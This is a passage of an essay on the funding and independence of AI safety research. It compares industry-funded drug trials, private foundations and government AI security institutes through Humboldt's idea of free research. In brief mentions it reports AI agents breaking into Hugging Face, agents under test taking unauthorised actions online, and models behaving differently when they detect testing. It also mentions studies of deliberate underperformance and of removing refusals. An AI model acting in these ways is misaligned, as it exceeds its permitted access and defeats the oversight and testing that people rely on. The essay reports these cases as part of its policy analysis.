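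The sponsored studies were similar to the others in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up and reported outcomes. They did slightly better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 from six papers. A reader checking the methods against a standard list would therefore have missed the bias. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained in University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect it.

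The reviewers write that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but their comparison alone can't show that sponsorship is the cause. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which could innocently explain some of the extra successes. It doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies fitted their own data less well, although this finding rests on few papers.

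Research on AI has nothing equivalent to this review, but some recent work measures how far industry is involved. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers grew in number and in influence, as measured by citations. They increasingly cited one another and cited papers without such funding less. This doesn't mean that the papers were wrong, since well-funded researchers may do better work, or have the computing power to do work that others want to cite. The figures stop at 2022, before most of the current spending on AI safety.

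The closest parallel outside AI is probably research on social media, where a few companies also own what outsiders want to study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) used public records to trace funding, collaboration and employment. It found that half of the research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and that in most cases the researchers had not disclosed them. A small group of scientists with long-standing industry relationships accounted for the pattern. Undisclosed ties were also common among the reviewers and editors who decided what to publish.

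Research with industry ties also focused less on the effects of platform-wide features. A scientist might study why certain users share false stories but not how the company's ranking system spreads them. Each paper could be sound while the literature as a whole neglected the company's part in the problem. This is only an association, since scientists who already prefer to study individual users may be more willing to work with a platform. Still, it suggests that checking for false results will not reveal every effect of industry money.

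Undisclosed interests also affect advice to governments. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, made recommendations on regulating AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of that article's seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president for AI research and co-founders of several AI firms, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. A minister who knew this might read a call for more evidence before regulation differently.

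The medical evidence is relevant to AI safety because AI developers, like drug manufacturers, have money at stake in what researchers find out about their products. Developers too can influence which tests researchers run and how they summarize the results. If careful methods did not protect medical researchers from this influence, AI researchers have little reason to think such methods will protect them.

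The size of the funding effect in drug trials does not carry over to AI safety research. Drug trials repeatedly test whether a treatment works better than an alternative, so reviewers can count the results. Safety research includes mathematical theory, attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how models reason, and much of it produces no result that could favour a particular product. The direction of the bias is also less predictable. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to succeed, but an AI developer might welcome an alarming result if it made its models look powerful or its own caution look justified. Comparing similar safety tests on the same models, paid for by different funders, would provide better evidence than further analogies with medicine.

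### What each payer wants

AI developers have the most obvious stake in safety research, and they do much of it themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund for the public benefit that would hold 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). But Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund is meant for other kinds of giving, and that Anthropic's safety research will continue inside the company.

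OpenAI's charitable foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. That stake makes up most of the foundation's wealth, which Olson puts at about $130 billion. If the foundation funded research that damaged OpenAI, it would therefore reduce its own ability to make grants. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of the company's critics, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

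Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder among the foundations without such a formal link. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

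Coefficient has sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant went through twelve days after the first conversation. Researchers benefit from the speed, but a few people's opinions about what matters now shape much of the field. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

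Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Her suspicion is easy to understand, since Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an online compilation, Moskovitz and Tuna also moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Berger told Ben Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A foundation might also turn down PauseAI because it thinks campaigning for a pause is a mistake, so the refusal alone does little to prove Elmore's accusation.

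The ties may grow closer as Anthropic's employees give away their wealth. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time), predicts that these donors will tend to favour similar organisations. The donors share friends, advisers and an interest in Anthropic's success, so no one would have to coordinate them. The post also considers the objection that employees of drug companies often donate to critics of the drug industry, and notes that governments and older foundations have begun to fund the field.

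Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would also depend on their share prices if new AI wealth funded it. Berger expects this wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that the donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. A serious accident could lower the companies' share prices just when the public most wanted an investigation. Unlike a pledge of shares, an endowment in other assets would avoid this problem.

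States can raise money through taxes regardless of what AI companies are worth. They have their own interests, but a state does not usually lose revenue when a study finds a product unsafe, so it has less reason than the manufacturer to care about the result.

### The public-good argument

Adam Smith argued for public funding of institutions that no individual would maintain, and his argument applies to much of AI safety research. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who have not paid are hard to exclude. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour fits this definition because any developer, insurer or ministry can use it.

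Suppose such a method costs £2 million to develop and would be worth £200,000 to each of thirty organisations. Together they would gain £6 million, three times the cost. Yet none would pay for it alone, and each would do best by waiting for the others to pay. A developer has even less reason to pay if the method might expose a fault in its own product. The state can solve the problem by taxing everyone a little to fund the method.

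One reply is that developers have commercial reasons to do the work themselves, because customers will avoid a model that causes harm. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also argues for research inside the companies, because some of it needs the newest models and enormous computing power, and because safety work should be done alongside building the model. An employee can also get a fault fixed before release, while an outsider may not see the model until millions of people are using it.

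This is a good argument for having safety researchers inside the companies, but a poor one for having them only there. A company has reason to fix faults that would drive customers away, but less reason to investigate harm to people who aren't its customers. OpenAI concedes that the field needs outside teams to pursue ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and that companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research.

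The size of Coefficient's grants raises a harder objection, that the state may not need to fund a public good if a foundation will spend $1 billion a year on it. Berger argues that creating safeguards for AI is a natural role for philanthropy because governments will not move as fast, and that philanthropists can build expertise before a government is ready to regulate. His example is Redwood Research. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November.

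Donations from Moskovitz and Tuna show that private donors will pay for this research too. But such donors are unusual, and nobody can require them to continue. The public-good argument shows that ordinary self-interest will supply too little research. These donations are an exception, and a government can welcome them without relying on them.

States, like companies, can also wait for each other to fund the research, because a method that British taxpayers pay for will protect Canadians equally well. Sharing the cost among several governments would help, and so would the hope of attracting researchers, which also motivated Prussia.

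Finally, the field may be shorter of capable people than of money. Barnes said in August 2026 that METR could raise the funds it needed and that the real limit was the supply of capable people. In an earlier appeal for donations, she had said that fundraising also constrained recruitment to some extent because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. If there are too few researchers, another large fund may mostly push up salaries. A state could do more by paying for university posts and doctoral students, which would add to the number of researchers. Few private donors would wait the five or ten years this takes, especially if they expect AI to transform the world sooner.

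### Hard cases

In February 2026, Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety group at the University of Stuttgart, received grants from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. According to the university's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026), he will use them to study deception by AI agents and whether models can detect when they are being tested. American foundations are thus paying for these projects, although a German state maintains the university.

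No developer can cancel the group's grants, so its funding is independent of developers in that respect. The group is less independent of the foundations, which could decline to renew the grants if they disliked the results or lost interest in the subject. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy created Schmidt Sciences. This connection is a good reason to disclose the source of the money, though it gives Google DeepMind no power over Hagendorff. His university post offers him some protection if it would continue without the grants. A doctoral student whose salary came entirely from the grants would have much less protection.

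The Alignment Project is the reverse case, a public programme that takes money from developers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government ministry, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services would supply computing resources. The other original partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA.

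OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders joined the programme in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new total at £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch. The announcement does not specify how much of the remaining £21.4 million is public money. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the programme's total is about $36 million, which is what Coefficient gave Redwood in a single grant.

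The institute assessed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection and only allows the programme to fund more proposals that have already passed review. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sits on the project's advisory board, but advising a programme is different from choosing its grantees, and he joined before OpenAI contributed.

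An individual grantee is therefore fairly well protected, because OpenAI has no direct way to stop the grant of someone whose work it dislikes. The programme is more exposed, because OpenAI could refuse to contribute to the next round. Officials who wanted its money might avoid subjects that embarrass developers, even without orders from a developer. The projects so far come from fields such as learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and many have little to do with testing products on sale. This may have nothing to do with the sponsors, since the institute tests models itself and may want the grants to cover what its own staff do not. If several projects in a second round examined the sponsors' models, that would be some evidence that the arrangement works.

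METR comes closer to financial independence from AI developers than either of these cases. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. None of its funders is a developer, and it has enough of them that it could probably survive losing one.

Its founder's past at OpenAI does not undo this. OpenAI can no longer dismiss her, and an evaluator that excluded everyone who had worked for a developer would lose many of the people who understand how developers work. Former staff become a problem if they keep shares, expect to return, or have to judge their own past work. An evaluator can require staff to sell their shares and not assign them to evaluate their own past work. It cannot stop them from returning to a developer later, though a waiting period would make returning less tempting.

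## Free research and research done for the government

Humboldt did not want the state to use its academy as a "technical or scientific committee" or to ask its universities for direct services, because he expected the state to gain more if it didn't. A government worried about AI has many questions, such as whether a new model could help someone attack a bank, and it may need the answer before the model goes on sale.

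The German word for such a committee is *Deputation*, and the reformed Prussian administration had advisory bodies by that name. In 1809 Humboldt drafted instructions for a scientific deputation attached to his section of the interior ministry. Its members were scholars who advised on curricula and textbooks and examined future teachers. Schleiermacher led the Berlin deputation from 1810. Humboldt evidently did not mind scholars working for the government, but he wanted it to use a separate body for this and leave the academy alone.

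### Three kinds of work

The AI safety research that a state might pay for differs in who chooses the question:

- In free research, the researcher chooses the question and may change it. The funder has chosen only the researcher, or at most a broad field.
- In goal-directed research, the state names a problem it wants solved, sometimes with a date, and researchers decide how to go about it.
- In testing for the state, the state names both the thing to examine and the question, because it has a decision to make, and researchers report the answer.

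Suppose a team studying whether a model lies to its users notices that the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. In free research, the team can drop its original question and study this behaviour instead. In goal-directed research, it can do so if the new question helps with the goal, and otherwise has to ask permission. A team testing for the state has to finish the original test first, because an official is waiting for the result.

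Qi and colleagues were doing free research when they removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. They chose the product, the method of attack and the time of publication, and no ministry had asked for the results.

The Alignment Project is goal-directed. The British government chose the subject, and outside researchers proposed ways of working on it. Much of the AI Security Institute's own research is also goal-directed. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its staff have a good deal of freedom in choosing how to pursue it. The institute has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published them in *Science*. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which tests in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Both studies serve the institute's mission, though a minister would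 be unlikely to have thought of either.

AISI also tests models for the state. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models in two years, with the developers' voluntary cooperation (Narayan 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI tested Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable 5 before Anthropic launched them.

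Some work is hard to classify as either free research or research done for the government. AISI has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. Two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A security minister needs this figure because it indicates how soon criminals will have a capability that a company can still restrict today. But it is also a general finding about the pace of AI, and AISI published it.

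The same experiment can be free research or research done for the government, depending on the arrangement under which it is carried out. A ministry could order Apollo Research's experiment on deliberate underperformance for a new model, and the experiment would then count as testing for the state. The two versions might differ only in who can stop the work and who sees the result first.

### Does the state gain most by asking for nothing?

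Humboldt's premise is that scholars do better work when the state leaves them alone, and that this work then serves the state better than anything the state could have ordered. Economists have produced good evidence on the first claim and much less on the second.

For *The Governance and Performance of Universities* (2010), Philippe Aghion and four other economists surveyed European universities in the top 500 of the Shanghai ranking, which mostly measures research. They asked, for example, whether the government had to approve a university's budget, whether the university could set professors' pay, and how much of its money it had to win in competition. Universities with more autonomy and more competition tended to produce more research. This correlation alone is weak evidence that autonomy improves research, because a government may simply give its best universities more freedom.

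To test for causation, Aghion and colleagues used three decades of US data. Politicians on the committees that allocate public money tend to send some of it to universities in their home states. When a state gains a seat on such a committee, its universities therefore receive extra money for a reason unrelated to the quality of their research. The economists found that this money led to more patents and publications if the universities were more autonomous and faced more competition. In an earlier policy paper based on the European survey, *Why Reform Europe's Universities?* (2007), they had estimated that additional money improved a university's research performance twice as much if the university controlled its own budget.

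These findings support Humboldt's view that the state gets more for its money when it interferes less, but they concern a university's freedom over matters such as salaries and budgets. A university with that freedom may still live largely on defence contracts, in which case the state is asking a great deal of it. Competition also mattered, but American universities compete for federal grants, and the agencies that award them often choose the subject. Humboldt counted on rivalry between the university and the academy, but he did not want scholars to compete for state commissions.

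Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso came closer to Humboldt's claim in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), which compared two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, chooses people rather than projects. It supports them for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, mostly funds projects that scientists have described in advance. Its grants are shorter and are hard to renew if the project fails.

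Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to award winners whose records resembled the HHMI group's. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and output of papers among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment, and they moved into new topics more often. One would expect more papers at both extremes from scientists who are free to take risks.

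Prestige might explain some of this, since scientists may cite a paper because its author has a famous post. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by looking at papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. After the appointment, those papers briefly gained a few extra citations, so prestige cannot account for a near doubling. Money is harder to rule out, because an HHMI appointment brings generous funds along with the freedom. The result may also hold only for scientists as good as these.

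Neither comparison addresses Humboldt's second claim. Citations show that other scientists found a paper useful, and patents show that somebody hoped to make money from an invention, but neither would help a minister decide whether hospitals may use a certain model. The evidence gives a state good reason to fund some AI safety researchers for long periods without asking for anything in particular, but it doesn't suggest that their work will answer the questions officials have this month.

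### The case for goals and deadlines

AI safety researchers may not have the years that the scientists in Azoulay's study had to fail and start again. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. AISI thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that AI would advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. If it does, a grant that takes ten years to produce useful results may produce them too late.

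Burnham set a goal and a date at once. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards for AI before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, next year and wants its members to agree on AI safety. Researchers choosing their own projects would probably not have written draft standards in time for the meeting.

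Secrecy is another reason for the state to ask for research directly. When the British government founded the institute, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on making a biological weapon would work, for example, a tester has to know what works. A free researcher would not normally have this knowledge, and most people would not want them to have it.

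Covid-19 vaccines show that research to a deadline can succeed, partly by drawing on earlier work that funders did not want. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have the first doses of a vaccine ready by January 2021. Regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine, which the programme had helped to pay for, in December 2020. The vaccine relied on a way of modifying messenger RNA that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published in 2005. The University of Pennsylvania had demoted Karikó in 1995, after she failed to win grants for her work on RNA, but she kept working on it.

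A deadline helped cancer research much less. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. Biologists did not yet understand how cancers arise, and the cure did not come. With the vaccine, by contrast, researchers knew what it had to do and how to test it in a trial.

A government can reasonably set a deadline for some questions in AI safety, as it could for the vaccine. Testers can find out within weeks, for example, whether a model will give a user instructions for making a nerve agent. But there is no agreed test yet for whether a model more capable than its overseers will do what they intend. If a minister demands an answer to that by March, researchers are likely to deliver something that only looks like one. Urgency is a reason to start early and fund more people with different ideas,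 but it doesn't make it easier to know which idea will work.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025 and gave it more work on crime. The institute has never been a separate legal body. It was a division of the science ministry until July 2026, when Burnham broke up that ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and his cabinet.

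Ministers set the AI Security Institute's mission, and other parts of government bring it questions. A letter published by the UK Parliament in 2025 describes the institute's research with the Home Office on crime, and its work with the defence ministry's scientists on whether AI's scientific abilities could also be used to cause harm. According to the institute's review of its first year, its advisory board in 2024 included Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside academics such as Yoshua Bengio.

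Until the end of September 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. She was therefore helping to attract AI investment while in charge of finding out how dangerous AI models are. Holding both roles meant that she could get a warning to the Prime Minister quickly, and there is no sign that it affected the institute's findings. Still, an adviser responsible for both may find it awkward when a test result threatens an investment.

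The institute publishes much of its research, but its staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority. In the case of the letter of 29 November, the prime minister had that authority. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to publish all of it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A prime minister who found the warning inconvenient could have kept it to himself. Private advice to a prime minister is a special case, though, and few people would expect a civil servant to publish it unasked.

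Companies also influence what the public learns. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that a company can mention government testing in its own report without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought its response adequate. The institute also has a reason not to criticise companies too harshly, since it needs their permission to test their models.

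The institute answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament, but MPs have had some trouble reaching it directly. In July 2026 the House of Commons business committee asked to meet its staff, and for almost two months nobody confirmed the request. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the institute's director (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute gave evidence alongside senior officials on 13 October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*).

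Accountability matters for a body that tests dangerous systems, as an incident Wählisch recounts shows. In July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and the public relied on the institute itself to discover and disclose the failure.

The institute cannot act on what it finds. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The peer wanted the institute to have legal power to delay such releases. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is more cautious about who should decide. It recommends that a government accountable to Parliament use research to decide which risks society accepts. This division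 of labour is sensible because testers can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice but have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable.

### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

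The change of mission altered which questions the centre was likely to ask. CAISI published research on security weaknesses in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and compared Chinese models with American ones. Such findings can be accurate, useful and relevant to safety, but a centre whose job includes helping American companies compete has less reason to look for equally embarrassing faults in American models.

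In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of the month, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and another official, asking them to let the centre publish again where possible. In the letter, printed in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and allow businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese models. His argument is close to Humboldt's idea that the state benefits most from research when it does not keep it to itself.

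An executive order of 2 June had meanwhile moved part of the testing into a classified process. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop this process, which would measure how well AI models can attack computers. The NSA decides when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Its director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

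The government has good reason to keep some details of its tests secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer would help criminals, and a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass. These reasons do not apply to the rules under which the government tests, which the administration has also withheld. It completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that outsiders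 cannot contest decisions made in this way.

The centre still formally answers to the Commerce Department. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The White House did not answer specific questions. The centre had no permanent director at the time. One director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Critics fear that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

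A centre with the president's attention can warn someone who is able to act, as AISI did in November. But if it can reach the public only through the president's staff, outsiders can't tell whether its silence means that a model is safe.

### Germany's planned institute

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to found an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). Germans had been debating whether criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos to attack the country's banks. On 30 June Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI.

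When Wählisch described the plans in early September, the government had not yet settled the institute's mandate. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host it. The institute was drawing on experts from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, but its relationship with these agencies was also unclear.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants the institute to study only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing. Bitkom's version would mainly be a testing laboratory, while the wider version would need much free and goal-directed research, since no standard test can show how AI is changing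 hospitals.

It is not yet clear who will set DE-AISI's research questions, who may withhold its findings, or which minister or parliamentary body it will answer to. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. He also wants the government to decide in advance which authority must act when the institute finds a serious danger. Such rules are much easier for Germany to agree on now, before any finding has embarrassed anyone.

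### What Humboldt's rule can cover

Humboldt's rule suits free research with little change. The state chooses capable people, pays them for long enough to let them fail, and asks for no particular result. Evidence from HHMI suggests that this produces more important work and more failures, and a finance ministry has to accept both.

Humboldt's argument for free research can partly cover research directed at a goal. Naming a problem already makes a demand on researchers, and Humboldt wanted the state to make few demands. But ministers can name the problem and demand nothing more, as the British government did with the Alignment Project. They would also have to accept it if researchers concluded that the goal was badly chosen. A team hired to improve a popular method for controlling AI still helps the state if it discovers that the method cannot work.

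Testing for the state falls outside the rule because it is the direct service that Humboldt told the state not to demand. A government that refused to order tests would have to rely on developers' word or hope that a free researcher happened to examine the right model in time. The state therefore has to choose what is tested, but it must not dictate the findings. This principle does not rule out the interference in the American case, where officials stopped CAISI from publishing, though nobody has shown that they told it what to conclude.

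A state therefore needs a rule about publication in addition to Humboldt's restraint. For example, testers could publish a summary of every assessment within a fixed period, unless a named official gave a written reason for secrecy that a parliamentary committee could examine. Free researchers should not need permission to publish, since they have not used the state's secrets. Making such a rule binding on a minister who opposes it is a separate legal problem.

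The state also needs a body to do the testing. If the same staff do both testing and research, urgent tests will tend to crowd out slow research, because a minister notices a late test long before a neglected idea. Separate bodies would also let free researchers check the testers' methods without criticising their own employer. But a laboratory confined to routine tests may struggle to hire good people. AISI attracts staff partly by offering them the chance to do research, early access to new models and large amounts of computing power.

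Schleiermacher led Prussia's scientific deputation in 1810 while he was also a professor at the new university, so the government got his advice without turning the university into a government office. An AI researcher could similarly keep a university post while spending a year or two testing models for the state. The government would choose her questions during that time, but she would have a job to return to if it disliked her answers.

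## Endowment or yearly budget

A university post is a safe place to return to only if the university's own income is safe. Humboldt's plan to secure the University of Berlin's income with land failed after he left office. Adolph Wagner recounted this in *Die Entwicklung der Universität Berlin 1810–1896*, a speech he gave as the university's rector on 3 August 1896. He considered Humboldt's motives worthier but thought the state had been right to refuse. Wagner, an economist, had seen the university's costs grow faster than he believed any fixed property could have paid for.

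### The plan to give the university land

Once complete, the university would get a little over two thirds of the 150,000 thalers a year granted to Berlin's scholarly institutions. The whole grant was a large sum for a defeated country. Before 1806, when Prussia had at least twice the means, it spent about 100,000 thalers a year on six universities.

The finance minister, Karl vom Stein zum Altenstein, suggested that the state hand over crown estates instead of paying this sum from the treasury. These were lands that the state owned and drew an income from, and the university and its sister institutions would own and manage them permanently. Humboldt strongly supported the idea. In his order of 16 August 1809, the king held out the prospect of such a gift, and officials began looking for unmortgaged estates worth 3 to 4 million thalers, as near to Berlin as possible. At that price, 150,000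 thalers was a return of 3.75 to 5 percent.

With the recent war in mind, supporters of the plan expected international law to protect a university's property from a conqueror better than it protected a state's treasury. The income would also no longer depend on the state's finances, which were then so bad that Prussia had fallen behind on its officials' salaries.

A new law was an obstacle to giving away crown estates. Prussia had forbidden any disposal of them since 1713. An edict of 6 November 1809 relaxed the ban because the state was desperate for money, but it required the proceeds to go towards debts the state had taken on to survive, and a gift would produce no proceeds. Altenstein proposed confiscating Catholic church land to replace the estates, but the ministers did not think they could do this at once. They were also reluctant to amend a law only months old, or to ask the assemblies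 of the nobles and towns for their consent.

Humboldt answered the critics in a report of 9 May 1810. He argued that only land could properly secure an institution of such size and importance. He also thought it good in itself for a scholarly institution to have an endowment that came from the state but did not depend on the views of whoever governed. Such an institution, he said, would have more independence, more inner dignity and more credit abroad. Five days later the ministers agreed on a compromise. The university would have free use of estates that yielded 150,000 thalers a year, and the state would keep ownership of them until it had church land to replace them.

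Humboldt resigned the following month. In March 1811 Friedrich von Schuckmann, who now headed his old section of the ministry, asked the chancellor, Karl August von Hardenberg, to drop the idea or at least delay it. Schuckmann feared that scholars who did not depend on the king for their living would stop caring whether he, his dynasty and the constitution survived. He wrote that scholars were prone to get carried away by theories, but however excited their heads became, they still had to eat, and whoever controlled their stomachs would "always manage the heads too". Hardenberg agreed within two weeks, and the university relied mainly on treasury grants from then on.

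Schuckmann and Humboldt both understood that an endowment would take away the state's power to stop scholars' pay. Both expected that power to influence scholars even if no minister ever used it, which is why Schuckmann wanted the state to have it and Humboldt did not. Schuckmann did not ask for power over what scholars investigated, and he mentioned their free scholarly work without objecting to it.

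### Wagner's case for the treasury

Wagner disliked Schuckmann's reasoning and suspected that some officials still shared it in 1896. But he thought the state could give professors much of the independence Humboldt wanted without giving them land. It could pay them on a fixed scale, as it paid its other officials, instead of bargaining with each of them and topping up salaries from funds the ministry spent as it liked. A professor with a right to his salary has less reason to please the minister, though the minister can still cut the professor's laboratory budget. Prussia had not made the reform by 1896, and Wagner complained that the differences between professors' incomes had grown too large.

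His main objection was that Humboldt and Altenstein had planned for a university that would stay the same size. He thought even the ablest officials of their time treated a fixed state of affairs as natural and did not expect an institution's needs to keep rising. Berlin began with 46 teachers and had about 345 by 1896. Professors' salaries fell from 72 percent of the university's budget in 1811–12 to 31 percent by 1896, while the share spent on institutes and collections rose from 24 to 53 percent.

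Laboratories and clinics caused most of the change. State grants for the institutes of natural science and medicine rose fourteenfold between 1834 and 1896, or about 4.3 percent a year. Wagner compared these institutes to large factories because mental work alone was no longer enough and they needed expensive equipment. The sixteen seminars and institutes in the humanities together received less than 18,000 marks, about a third of the library's budget.

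The state could pay for this because its income had grown. Wagner calculated that the planned university would have cost each Prussian about 7 pfennigs a year in 1812, in 1896 money. The much larger university of 1896 cost only 7.5 pfennigs a head because Prussia had gained territory and people. Tax revenue had kept pace with the university's costs because it came from the whole economy.

Wagner benefited from the system he defended, and he was speaking on the birthday of the king who had founded the university. He also defended the military budget and praised the dynasty at length. He was an ardent patriot and may have meant every word, and he was willing to criticise the ministry's salary policy. But his figures show only that the treasury was generous, and dependence on a generous treasury can still make professors careful about what they say.

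### Whether land could have kept pace

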